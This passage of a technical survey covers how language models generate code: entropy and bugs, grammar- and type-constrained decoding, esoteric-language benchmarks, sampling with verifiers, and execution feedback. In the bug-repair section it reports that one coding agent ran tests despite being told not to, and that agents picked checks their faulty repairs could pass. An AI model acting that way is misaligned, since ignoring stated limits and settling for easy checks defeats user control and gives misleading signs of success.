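The order fits the theory, but there may be other explanations. Recipes share a small set of ingredients and actions, and the mostly Korean learners were answering only 20 essay questions. Even the science fiction was 2 bits below general English, so a narrower range of writing may account for about 2 bits of the difference. The paper describes the evidence as consistent with the theory but not conclusive.

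Programmers nearly always write `i = i + 1` rather than `i = 1 + i`, although the grammar allows both and they do exactly the same thing. In their 2019 paper, Casalnuovo, Lee and colleagues rewrote Java expressions from real projects in equivalent ways, for example by swapping the two sides of a sum or adding unnecessary brackets. Models trained on other projects generally gave the rewritten versions a lower probability than the originals. People shown pairs of versions also tended to prefer the one that the model rated more probable. Grammar and meaning can't explain these preferences, so some of the predictability of code must come from convention. A model can learn a convention only from examples, which makes it hard to separate the effect of strict syntax from the effect of plentiful data.

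### Predictable programs that are wrong

Buggy code tends to be somewhat less predictable than other code. In *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code*, Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues (2015) studied 8,296 bug fixes in ten Java projects. They identified the fixes by words such as "error" or "fix" in the programmers' notes, and treated the lines that each fix deleted as buggy. In fixes that deleted at most two lines, the buggy lines had 1.7 to 1.8 bits more entropy than other lines. The difference fell to about 0.8 bits when they included fixes of up to 30 lines, perhaps because large fixes also replace many harmless lines.

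Entropy usually fell when programmers fixed a bug. In one project, a programmer called `setSuccess` where the same file used `trySuccess` in three similar places. Correcting the call lowered the line's entropy from 5.96 bits to 1.34. A model that generates probable code would tend to avoid this kind of mistake without running the code.

Entropy, however, is a weak way to find bugs. Only about 0.15% of the lines in the study were buggy, so most surprising lines were fine. For someone inspecting 5% of the code, starting with the most surprising lines was only 17% better than choosing lines at random. Declarations are naturally more surprising than loops, and adjusting for the type of line made the method more than twice as good as random choice, comparable with two established bug-finding tools.

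Some bugs are also highly predictable. In one case, a programmer copied a line containing `maxChunkSize` and forgot to change the name to `maxHeaderSize`. The wrong line had low entropy because it already appeared elsewhere in the project. Correcting it raised the entropy by 5.75 bits, so a model that output the more probable line would have reproduced the bug.

Average entropy also gives every token the same weight. A loop that uses `<` where it needs `<=` differs from the correct version in one token, which hardly changes the average over a whole file but can make the result wrong. These studies also measure how well a model predicts the next token when a person wrote everything before it. A model writing its own program has to build on its earlier choices, including any mistakes.

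Entropy also does not depend on what the user had in mind. `sorted(xs)[-2]` is short and conventional, so a model may well assign it a very high probability after the request "Return the second largest number in a list". For [5, 5, 3] this code returns 5, and its probability after that request is the same whether the user wants 5 or 3.

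## Experiments with grammar, types and unfamiliar languages

Grammar makes code easier to predict, but it doesn't necessarily help a model write programs that work. To test whether it does, some researchers enforce the formal rules while a model writes, then check whether more of its programs pass their tests. Others ask for programs in rarely used languages whose rules are just as strict, which removes the advantage of familiarity.

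### Enforcing a grammar token by token

Constrained decoding blocks, while a model writes, every next token that would break a formal rule. Suppose the model has written `sorted(xs` and has assigned a probability to each possible next token. A parser, which is software that tracks grammatical structure, has read the same text. Its state records that a round bracket is open and that a complete expression stands inside it. From this state the parser works out which tokens could still lead to a valid program. The software sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again. With invented numbers, and ignoring the rest of the vocabulary, the calculation looks like this:

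| Next token | Model's probability | Can a valid program follow? | Probability after renormalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| `)` | 0.60 | Yes | 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75 |
| `,` | 0.20 | Yes | 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25 |
| `]` | 0.15 | No | 0 |
| `;` | 0.05 | No | 0 |

The model picks a token using the last column, the parser updates its state, and the cycle repeats. The software allows the model to stop only when the program is complete.

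An ordinary compiler can't do the parser's job here because it rejects every unfinished program, including `sorted(xs`. Constrained decoding instead needs to check whether some continuation would make the text valid.

Renormalising keeps the permitted tokens in their original proportions, three to one in this example. But it only takes the next token into account. The model may choose a permitted token because it is part of a likely program, even though the constraints block the rest of that program.

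### From grammar to types

*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) extended the method from grammar to types, using TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with a type system. In one example, the program so far ends in `parseInt(num`, where `num` holds a number but `parseInt` requires text as its first input. CodeLlama 34B, an open model, continued with `, 10)`, which is grammatical but doesn't compile.

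The type-constraining software tracks the type of each variable and the type that each position requires, and searches for operations that lead from one to the other. In TypeScript, calling a number's `toString` function produces text, so the software allows `.toString()` and blocks `, 10)`. With this constraint, CodeLlama generated `.toString()` and completed the program correctly.

Mündler and colleagues tested six open models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on TypeScript versions of HumanEval, the problem set that OpenAI wrote for Codex, and MBPP, another set of short programming problems. When the models wrote or translated programs without constraints, syntax errors accounted for only 9.0% of the non-compiling programs on HumanEval and 4.9% on MBPP, so even a perfect grammar check could have made at most that share compile. Type constraints cut compile errors by 75.3% on HumanEval and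 52.1% on MBPP.

The effect on correctness was much smaller, because most programs compiled anyway. On HumanEval, Qwen2.5 32B produced 17 non-compiling programs in 636 attempts without constraints and 2 with them, and the share that passed the tests rose from 79.6% to 81.8%. Averaged over the models, type constraints raised the pass rate by 3.5% of its original value for writing programs and 5.0% for translating them. The gain was 37% for repairing programs that didn't compile, all of which started with the kind of error that the constraints prevent.

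Even with Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, the first token picked satisfied the type rules in 99.4% of cases. The models had learned most of these rules from data, so there were few mistakes left for enforcement to prevent.

### When the rules get in the way

Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, tested the same six models with the same type-constraining software and got the opposite result. The table shows the percentage of HumanEval programs that passed their tests in each study. The figures from Biagiola and colleagues are averages over ten runs at the lowest temperature they tried, where a model mostly picks its most probable token.

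| Model | Mündler and colleagues: no constraints | Mündler and colleagues: types | Biagiola and colleagues: no constraints | Biagiola and colleagues: types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.1 | 30.2 | 35.7 | 32.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.6 | 58.3 | 58.4 | 50.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 69.5 | 71.2 | 70.4 | 67.6 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 68.9 | 71.1 | 74.8 | 68.0 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 41.0 | 43.4 | 50.3 | 46.5 |
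| Qwen2.5 32B | 79.6 | 81.8 | 82.3 | 72.3 |

Unconstrained writing produced more correct programs in 22 of 24 comparisons across both problem sets and three temperatures. The other two comparisons showed no significant difference.

The two studies applied the constraints to different programs. Mündler and colleagues first let each model write freely, and repeated the attempt under constraints only if the program failed to compile. They did this because their software covers only part of TypeScript and they wanted to estimate what a checker for the whole language would achieve. But a program that doesn't compile already counts as a failure, so the second attempt couldn't lower the score. A second attempt without constraints might also have succeeded in some of these cases. Biagiola and colleagues applied constraints to every program from the start, including those the model would have got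 right without them.

Biagiola and colleagues attribute the harm from constrained decoding to gaps in the constraining software, which doesn't support features such as imports, user-defined types and forward references (using a function before defining it). They took 4,231 programs that Gemma 2 2B had written without constraints and that the real TypeScript compiler accepted. The constraining software rejected 982 of them, or 23%. During constrained decoding, each of these false negatives forces the model away from a valid program.

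In one example, the model wrote a loop that called `isPalindrome`, a function it defined later. The software blocked the name because the function didn't exist yet. The model had already written `is`, so it completed the name as `isNaN`, an existing function that tests whether a value is not a number. It then tried to redefine the missing logic in a helper that the program never called. The result compiled but gave wrong answers. In other cases, the same substitution led the model to repeat tokens until it ran out of time.

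Qwen2.5 32B lost 10 percentage points on HumanEval. Timeouts explain only part of this loss, since the model reached the time or length limit in about 3.5% of attempts. Crashes of the constraining software seem to account for roughly another 3 points. The result therefore partly reflects the incompleteness of one tool, and a checker for all of TypeScript might do better.

Biagiola and colleagues also trained two of the models by rewarding them for programs that the tool accepted. This raised Qwen's constrained score on HumanEval from 72.3% to 77.6%, still below its unconstrained score of 82.0%. For Gemma 2 2B, the gap between constrained and unconstrained scores nearly disappeared, but mainly because the unconstrained score fell from 35.7% to 32.8%. The reward depended only on passing the type check, so a program that compiled but behaved incorrectly received the same reward as a correct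 one.

A complete set of rules is easier to write for a simpler language. Biagiola and colleagues chose TOML, a format for configuration files, and asked models to write 100 files from descriptions. With the full TOML grammar enforced, the share of files that exactly matched the reference answer rose from 31.3% to 48.1% for Gemma 2 2B, and from 40.3% to 41.3% for Qwen2.5 32B. It stayed at 62.5% for Qwen3-Coder-Next, a newer model with 80 billion parameters, which made almost no syntax errors even without the grammar enforced.

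TOML treats `port = 80` and `port= 80` as the same, but people usually write the first. When the grammar was changed to forbid the space before an equals sign, Qwen3-Coder-Next's score fell from 62.5% to 1.9%, and it ran out of time on 86.5% of attempts. Banning comments had no such effect. The model had evidently learned the spacing convention along with TOML's grammar, much as models learn to expect `i = i + 1` rather than `i = 1 + i`.

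Enforcing grammar during decoding adds little for capable models, and doing it badly damages their output. Strict syntax may still have helped these models learn the language, since its rules have no exceptions, but constrained decoding can't measure that benefit because it is applied after training.

Models make compile errors more often in some languages than in others. Mündler and colleagues cite tests of models from 2024 and early 2025 in which 18% to 39% of Rust programs failed to compile, compared with 40% to 60% of OCaml and Haskell programs. All three languages have strict type systems, but OCaml and Haskell are much rarer in training data, and their strict rules evidently didn't make up for the lack of examples.

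### The same problems in rare languages

In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) tested the effect of familiarity more directly. They wrote 80 programming problems and asked five models to solve them in esoteric languages, which people invent as jokes or puzzles rather than for practical work. Each language has an exact grammar, defined semantics and an interpreter to run its programs. Each is also Turing-complete, so it can in principle express any computation Python can.

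The table shows how many GitHub projects are tagged with each language and the best score any model achieved with any of five prompting methods.

| Language | How a program works | GitHub projects | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Ordinary code with named variables and functions | 684,596 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | Eight symbols move along a row of memory cells and change them | 2,028 | 6.2% |
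| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks count as instructions | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | Execution moves in four directions over a grid of characters | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | Functions act on other functions, with no variables | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | The lines of a play set, change and print values | 11 | 2.5% |

Python therefore has between 340 and more than 60,000 times as many projects as each of the esoteric languages. Tags miss many projects, but the differences are too large for this to matter much.

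The problems come in four levels of difficulty. Easy ones include adding two integers, medium ones include finding the second largest distinct number in a list, and the hardest include counting how many pairs in a list are out of order. To solve a problem, a program had to produce exactly the right output on all six tests. GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems in both Python and JavaScript. In the five esoteric languages, no model solved anything above the easy level.

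The prompts included each language's documentation. Adding three solved examples raised scores by only 0.8 percentage points on average. Sharma and Chopra contrast this with earlier work on Pyth, a language derived from Python, where examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8%. In another condition, a model could run its program, see the output and error messages, and revise the program for up to five rounds. With this feedback, GPT-5.4 solved 9 of 80 problems in Befunge-98, the best result in the study. It solved 7 with the examples alone and 2 with neither examples nor feedback.

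The type of failure also differed between languages. In GPT-5.4's first attempts at Brainfuck and Befunge-98, only 15% to 20% of programs had syntax errors, and many of the others ran but gave wrong answers. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70% to 100% failed before they could run. Sharma and Chopra interpret this as an effect of scarcity, because a model needs some exposure to learn a language's syntax and more to learn how to express an algorithm in it. The project counts don't fit this explanation neatly. Whitespace has more projects than Befunge-98, but syntax errors were its main type of failure, and Befunge-98 has the highest score with far fewer projects than Brainfuck.

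The required answer format may also have lowered the models' results in Whitespace. The models tended to add visible text, such as an English introduction, and the interpreter rejected any program that contained it, although the paper says Whitespace ignores visible characters. Even if the interpreter had ignored the visible text, the spaces between the English words would have counted as instructions and probably broken the program.

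Whatever the exact cause, these results rule out a simple version of the argument from formal syntax. Scores fell from 100% to almost nothing even though the models, problems and tests were the same and every language had exact rules.

### Agents that write programs to write programs

Three months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave the same problems to coding agents. They left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow. Each agent worked through all 80 problems in one session per language. It could create files, run commands, reuse earlier work and test its programs any number of times. It could submit up to three programs for each problem, and saw their results on the hidden tests but not the inputs or expected outputs.

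The average score over the four languages ranged from 11.3% for Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to 99.7% for GPT-5.4. Anthropic's Claude models scored 24.7% (Haiku 4.5), 66.3% (Sonnet 4.6) and 86.9% (Opus 4.6), and OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.4 mini scored 32.5%. Two further sessions with each agent and language gave nearly identical results. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from Python projects, all six agents score between 73.0% and 79.6%.

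GPT-5.4 appeared in both studies at the same reasoning setting. The table gives the number of problems it solved out of 80.

| Language | One attempt | Up to five rounds of feedback | As a coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Befunge-98 | 2 | 9 | 80 |
| Brainfuck | 2 | 5 | 79 |
| Shakespeare | 2 | 2 | 80 |
| Whitespace | 0 | 0 | 80 |

In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate the code instead of writing it directly. Sharma and colleagues call this strategy metaprogramming. The agents' instructions contained no suggestion to use it.

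In the programming language Brainfuck, the program `>[-<+>]<` adds the second memory cell to the first. It moves right to the second cell, then repeats the bracketed part until that cell is zero. Each repetition subtracts one, moves left, adds one to the first cell and moves right again. The program then returns to the first cell. Adding 999 and 1 is harder, because a cell can hold only the numbers 0 to 255 and input arrives as characters, so the digit 5 has the value 53. The program must convert the characters, store the numbers digit by digit, carry between digits and convert the result back. Whoever writes it must also keep track of the current cell throughout, because a single extra `>` makes every later symbol act on the wrong cell.

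Opus 4.6 first wrote the addition program directly in Brainfuck, but the 1,884-character program failed. The agent then wrote a Python library that named the memory cells, tracked the current position and generated the symbols for standard operations such as copying a value. It used the library to generate a 24,500-character Brainfuck program, which passed all six tests. The agent could then reuse the library, and fix a failed program by correcting the Python instead of the long string of symbols.

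To test how much this strategy mattered, Sharma and colleagues forbade it for the two strongest agents. In Brainfuck, Opus 4.6 fell from 64 solved problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. The strategy also worked when the agents had to write the generator in a language other than Python. They solved 63 and 77 problems, respectively, with JavaScript, and 55 and 79 with Rust.

The ban also removed the agents' access to the command line, which they could have used for other purposes, such as writing test scripts, so some of the drop may come from losing these tools. Still, the results with three different generator languages suggest that the agents needed a familiar language to work in, and that any of several would work.

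Sharma and colleagues ran a further experiment to find out what the weaker agents were missing. They gave these agents the successful strategy, drawn mainly from Opus 4.6's sessions, in two forms. The first was written advice to use a generator, build reusable parts, test locally and correct the generator rather than its output. The second added a small library of working code for tasks such as assigning memory cells and printing decimal numbers, with no solutions to the test problems. The table shows how many of the 80 problems each agent solved.

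| Agent and language | No help | Advice | Advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Haiku 4.5, Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5, Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Telling agents the idea made little difference. With the library, Sonnet 4.6 matched Opus 4.6's unaided score in Brainfuck and exceeded it in Befunge-98. A small amount of suitable code made up for the shortage of public examples, at least for agents that could build on it, which Haiku 4.5 could not.

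Feedback also helped some models more than others. Sharma and colleagues limited the agents to 3, 5, 15 or 30 test runs per problem and compared the results with unlimited runs. Opus 4.6 solved more problems in both languages as the limit rose. Sonnet 4.6 improved in Befunge-98 but not in Brainfuck, and Haiku 4.5 stayed near the bottom in both. An error message shows that a program is wrong, but the agent still has to work out how to fix it.

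Opus 4.6 solved all of the first 20 Befunge-98 problems with about half as many tokens as Sonnet 4.6, so the stronger agents weren't simply writing more. Once Opus 4.6 had a reusable method, each further problem took less work.

### Data, feedback and difficulty

The most common explanation for the fall from 100% to 11.2% is that models have seen a great deal of Python and very little Befunge-98. But in the agent study, GPT-5.4 went from solving 5 Brainfuck problems to solving 79 without any additional training, so the shortage of Brainfuck in its training data can't have set a fixed limit on what it could do. Much of the improvement depended on being able to work in a common language instead. Plentiful data in one language may therefore help a model with other languages too, because the model can use the first to build tools for the others.

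Shakespeare has the fewest public projects of the languages studied, yet GPT-5.4 solved every problem in it. On the study's project page, Sharma and colleagues report that banning generators barely affected the results in Shakespeare and Whitespace. For the strongest agents, documentation and repeated testing seem to have been enough to learn a language from almost no prior examples. The ban's small effect is more surprising in Whitespace, because Opus 4.6 had used a generator there from its first submission and, according to the paper, ordinary editing tools tend to corrupt the invisible characters.

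It isn't possible to say how much of the improvement came from any one change. Compared with the models in the first study, the agents had unlimited test runs instead of five rounds, a command line, three submissions per problem and files that they could carry over from one problem to the next. Even without generators, GPT-5.4 solved 29 Brainfuck problems as an agent and 5 in the earlier study, so the other changes probably mattered too. Feedback on its own is also a poor explanation, since all six agents could test their programs without limit and three of them averaged less than a third of the problems. (Whether running code helps as much in ordinary languages is a separate question.)

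A more basic objection is that these languages are rare because they are hard to use, so the low scores might reflect that difficulty rather than a lack of training data. Urban Müller designed Brainfuck to have the smallest possible compiler, with no concern for the people who would write in it. Even a human expert would take much longer to sort a list in Brainfuck than in Python.

Sharma and Chopra reply in an appendix that difficulty alone doesn't normally reduce leading models to single-digit scores. They cite AI systems that solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and others that made new mathematical discoveries. But these achievements involve a different kind of difficulty. Adding two integers requires no insight. It is hard in Brainfuck because it requires writing thousands of symbols without a mistake, which an Olympiad proof doesn't.

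Sharma and Chopra also cite a test in which models had to recognise convex functions. Scores fell from about 1.0 to 0.2 as the functions grew from 2 nested layers to 100. They contrast this gradual decline with the sudden drop to zero in their own results. But the test also shows that length and nesting can sharply reduce a model's performance even in a familiar notation, which is roughly the objection.

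The most relevant comparison is with Rust and other practical languages that have less public code than Python. Models score nearly as well in these languages as in Python, which suggests that a moderate shortage of data does little harm. But this doesn't separate the effect of scarce data from the effect of awkward language design, because Rust is designed for practical use and has a large community.

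The success of the Python generators supports the objection, at least for Brainfuck. A working generator has to use each Brainfuck symbol correctly. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could evidently do this, so unfamiliar semantics can't be the main reason they failed when writing Brainfuck by hand. Keeping track of a long program was the harder part. The many syntax errors in Shakespeare seem to come more from a lack of exposure, since its rules are strange but its programs don't require keeping track of as much detail.

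A further complication is that companies have little reason to train models on languages that nobody pays for, so an esoteric language lacks both public examples and deliberate training. The lack of training may matter as much as the lack of examples, since developers can use tests as rewards to improve a model in a language with little existing code.

Sharma and Chopra accept that their results don't prove that scarce data is the cause. They suggest inventing a small language and varying how much of it a model sees in training, while keeping the complexity of its syntax the same. Researchers could, for example, create one version that resembles Python with new keywords and another that resembles Brainfuck, then train identical models on 100, 10,000 or a million programs in each. If data matters most, scores should rise with the number of programs in both versions. If awkward syntax matters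 more, the Brainfuck-like version should remain hard even after a million programs.

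## Experiments that run programs to choose and repair answers

Running a program can improve a model's answer without changing the model. A developer can ask for many programs and keep one that passes some tests, or show the model what its program did and let it revise the program. These experiments measure the benefit of running programs separately from the benefit of training.

### Drawing many programs

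A language model picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so it can answer the same request with a different program each time. Pass@k measures how much the extra attempts help. Suppose researchers draw *n* programs for a problem, and *c* of them pass the tests. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced Codex, estimated pass@k for that problem as:

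1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* programs out of *n*, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick only failures, so the fraction is the chance that all *k* programs picked fail. If one of ten programs passes and *k* is 5, the fraction is 126/252 and pass@5 is one half, because the passing program is equally likely to be among the five picked or the five left behind.

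A more obvious estimate takes the share of programs that passed, *p* = *c*/*n*, and computes 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. In this example it gives 41%. This estimate is too low on average, while the formula with combinations is unbiased. The result rises more slowly as *p* increases, so an overestimate of *p* raises it less than an equal underestimate lowers it.

Extra attempts can make a model much more likely to solve a problem. If it has a 5% chance of success on each attempt, the chance that 50 independent attempts all fail is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so the chance that at least one is right is about 92%.

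Benchmark scores rise more slowly with extra attempts because the problems vary widely in difficulty. Codex solved 28.8% of its benchmark problems with one program per problem, 46.8% with ten and 72.3% with a hundred. If each program had had a 28.8% chance of solving any problem, ten programs per problem would have solved 97% of them. For three sample problems in the paper, a single program's chances were 90%, 17% and 0.5%.

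### Why the gain depends on a verifier

Generating fifty programs helps little if the user can't tell which one is right, because a program picked at random still has only a 5% chance of being correct, however many the model has written.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 programs are right, and a verifier accepts every right program and 10% of the wrong ones. It then accepts 50 right programs and 95 wrong ones, so 50 of the 145 accepted programs, or about 34%, are right. If the verifier accepts only 1% of the wrong programs, or about 9.5 of them, that share rises to 84%.

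In general, let *p* be the chance that a program is right, *a* the share of right programs that the verifier accepts, and *f* the share of wrong programs that it accepts. A program is both right and accepted with probability *pa*, and both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − *p*)*f*. The chance that an accepted program is right is the first of these divided by their sum:

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

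The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula, so further attempts make the verifier more likely to accept something but don't make an accepted program more likely to be correct. False negatives matter less. If *f* is zero, a verifier that rejects half of the correct programs only makes the search take longer.

By the same formula, a stronger model's accepted programs are more likely to be correct. If a model writes correct programs half the time and the false positive rate is still 10%, 91% of its accepted programs are correct. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found a gap of this kind in practice in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They drew at least 200 programs per HumanEval problem from each of several models, kept those that passed the original tests, and ran these against a much larger set of tests. Weaker models had a larger share of accepted programs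 that were wrong. Some models could not have matched a single attempt by OpenAI's GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. They speculate that weaker models understand the problems less well, but some gap would appear even if the tests were equally good at catching every model's mistakes.

They also calculated when a model should stop trying. Assuming that a wrong program that passes the tests does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even if computing was free. Models solve the easy problems within a few attempts. Correct programs are rare on the remaining problems, so a program that passes is more likely to be wrong.

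### Choosing by tests and by agreement

"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" (2021) compared two ways of choosing a program. Codex-S, a version of Codex with further training on correct functions, solved 37.7% of the problems with a single program. Choosing the most predictable of 100 programs, the one with the lowest average surprisal, raised this to 44.5%. Choosing one that passed the tests raised it to 77.5%. The same tests were used to choose and grade the program, so the last figure is the share of problems for which at least one of the 100 programs passed.

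A second experiment was closer to real use. Competition problems usually come with a few worked examples that anyone may use, while the organisers keep the grading tests hidden. Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 programs per problem and kept those that gave the correct output on three worked examples. The table shows the share of problems solved on the hidden tests.

| Difficulty | One program, unfiltered | One program that passed the examples | Any of the 1,000 programs |
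|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 4.1% | 22.8% | 25.0% |
| Interview | 0.1% | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| Competition | 0.02% | 3.0% | 3.2% |

Three examples were enough to recover most of the available gain, but later work found that the hidden tests in such collections accepted many wrong programs.

In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind used the same idea on a larger scale. They generated up to a million programs per problem but submitted at most ten. Running the programs on the worked examples in each problem eliminated about 99% of them. About a tenth of the problems had no programs left after this step, and many others still had tens of thousands.

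To choose among the survivors, they trained a second model to write new inputs, without expected results. They ran every surviving program on these inputs and grouped the programs that gave identical outputs. They then submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest, because right programs all behave alike while wrong ones can go wrong in many ways. For the largest AlphaCode model, the share of problems solved on the validation set was:

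| Programs drawn per problem | Filtered by examples | Filtered, then grouped by behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16.9% | 21.0% |
| 10,000 | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 28.2% | 31.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 31.8% | 34.2% |

Running programs and grouping them by behaviour doesn't require a specification, and it isn't possible with prose. But the largest group reflects the most common interpretation of the request, which may not be the user's. If most programs for "the second largest number in a list" count duplicates, the largest group returns 5 for [5, 5, 3], even if the user wants 3.

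### Fields with and without automatic verifiers

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) compared fields directly, using five sets of tasks. Three had an automatic verifier: competition programming, bug reports from SWE-bench Lite, and proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The other two were mathematics word problems, for which the researchers had the answers but a user would not.

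In all five sets of problems, the share that at least one sample solved kept rising as the number of samples grew. On SWE-bench Lite, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time scored 43%. On MATH, the harder set of word problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 82.9% of the problems correctly at least once in 100 samples and 98.4% in 10,000.

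Brown and colleagues tried to pick out those right answers by taking the most common answer, by taking the one that a reward model scored highest, and by combining the two methods. Over the same range of samples, their best result rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Voting can't find a right answer that appears once in a thousand samples. The reward model could in principle have found one by recognizing sound reasoning. When the researchers read 105 solutions with correct answers to the easier problems, the reasoning was sound in more than 90% of them.

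The comparison is too favorable to code, though. The 56% applies only if a developer can try all 250 repairs on the tests that decide whether the bug is fixed, and for a new bug those tests don't exist yet. A fairer comparison would use only what is available when the developer is fixing the bug.

Jain did this for SWE-bench Verified by choosing among 26 candidate repairs for each bug. Choosing with tests that a model had written solved 43.7% of the bugs, barely more than the 42.8% solved by choosing with a model that ran nothing and only read the record of the agent's work. Combining the two methods solved 51.0%, so each must have caught mistakes that the other missed. A similar combined verifier raised DeepSWE's score from 42.2% with one attempt to 59% when the verifier chose among 16. These gains are substantial, but much smaller than those from trying repairs on the grading tests.

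Researchers have also looked for better ways to choose among answers when no tests can be run. In *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability*, Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues (2026) picked the answer whose final part had the lowest entropy. This did about as well as voting across seven sets of mathematics, science and coding problems. But it also works on answers that a program can't easily compare, such as engineering designs, where it beat a single attempt by 20%.

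### Repairing a program

Instead of sampling many programs, a coding agent usually writes one, runs it, reads the output and revises it. Suppose it has written `sorted(set(xs))[-2]` and tries the list [5, 5]. Python stops with the message "list index out of range", and the agent can add a check for lists with only one distinct value. It still has to decide what the function should return in that case, because the error message doesn't specify it.

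Some feedback narrows the search for a fix more than other feedback. If a check reports only "failed", the agent has to work out what went wrong. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) distinguishes compiler errors, which reveal faults in structure, from test results and from the crashes found by fuzzers, which are tools that feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs. Each crash comes with a specific input that causes it.

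If this loop explained much of the models' success, removing it should clearly hurt their performance. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 200 bugs, the first 100 from each of two versions of SWE-bench. They used three agents: Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's Codex (not the 2021 model of the same name) with GPT-5.2, and the open-source OpenCode with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. In one condition, the agents could run anything. In another, the researchers told them not to run the project's code and left out the libraries it needed, but the agents could still read and search the files. The table shows the percentage of bugs fixed.

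| Agent | Lite, no execution | Lite, unlimited | Verified, no execution | Verified, unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 63 | 64 | 64 | 67 |
| Codex | 74 | 73 | 73 | 75 |
| OpenCode | 7 | 6 | 13 | 14 |

Execution raised the success rate of the two commercial agents by an average of 1.25 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Across all three agents, it turned 29 failures into successes and 24 successes into failures. Claude Code sometimes ran tests despite the rule against it, so the researchers repeated the Verified experiment with the commands blocked. It then fixed 63 bugs, compared with 67 when it could run them freely.

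Each comparison used only 100 bugs, so a benefit of a few points could easily go unnoticed. Only one of the six was precise enough to rule out a five-point difference. Still, these agents clearly didn't need to run code to fix most of the bugs.

One reason is that the commercial agents rarely needed help to find the fault. On the bugs they fixed in both conditions, they edited a correct file more than 95% of the time with or without execution. More than half of their attempts consisted of a single edit. The survey also describes QualityFlow, a system in which a model predicts a program's test results by working through the code step by step instead of running it. On the short problems in MBPP, these predictions had precision and recall above 98%. When a model can predict what familiar code will do, running the code provides little new information.

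A second reason, suggested by the agents' failures, is that they chose checks their faulty repairs could pass, so the results gave them no reason to continue. Claude Code failed to fix 58 bugs whether or not it could execute code. When it could, it nearly always ran tests after editing, and in 81% of those cases at least one run passed. For Codex the figure was 100%.

OpenCode, which used a much weaker model, had the opposite problem. It ran tests after editing in only about half of its failed attempts, and a test passed in 11% of those. It often changed its code after a test run, but the changes seldom fixed the bug. Extra test runs likewise did little for the weakest agent in the esoteric languages.

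OpenCode did best when its instructions allowed just one test run, fixing 14% and 17% of the bugs in the two sets. Lin and colleagues suggest that the output from unlimited test runs fills the model's context. But OpenCode largely did not follow the one-run limit. It attempted about 13 runs per Lite bug when allowed one and about 11 when allowed any number, so something else in the instructions may explain the better result.

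These bugs may also unusually favour an agent that can't run code. SWE-bench consists of bugs that well-known Python projects had already fixed in public, so a model may have seen the fixes in training. Lin and colleagues found that the agents usually wrote different repairs in the two conditions. This is evidence against word-for-word recall, but it doesn't rule out general familiarity with the projects. Feedback did help GPT-5.4 in the esoteric language Befunge-98, where models had little to remember. Running code probably matters most when a model can't predict a program's behaviour by reading it. It may also matter for tasks this experiment didn't cover, such as making a program faster, where the agent needs to measure the result.

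### Tests from the model and from elsewhere

When a project has no test for a new bug, the agent can write one. By the usual standard, which *ExecCritic* (2026) describes, the test should fail on the original program and pass on a correct repair. The agent can check that the test fails on the original program, but not that it passes on a correct repair, because it doesn't yet have a repair it knows is correct.

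Many of these tests are wrong. *REAgent* (2026) checked model-written tests against repairs the projects' developers had made. When models wrote tests directly, only 13% were correct on average. A method that revises the tests over several rounds raised this to between 23% and 46%.

A wrong test can mislead an agent in two ways. Suppose the user wants a program that returns 3 for `[5, 5, 3]`. If the model misreads the request, it may write `sorted(xs)[-2]` and a test that expects 5. The wrong program then passes because the test contains the same mistake. The model may also write the right program but the wrong test. The program then fails, and the agent may change it until it returns 5.

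*REAgent* nevertheless found that imperfect tests improved results. Wrong tests do less harm when choosing among many candidates than when repairing one. A wrong test that every candidate fails lowers all their scores equally, so their ranking stays the same. In a repair loop, the same test can lead the model to change a program that was already correct.

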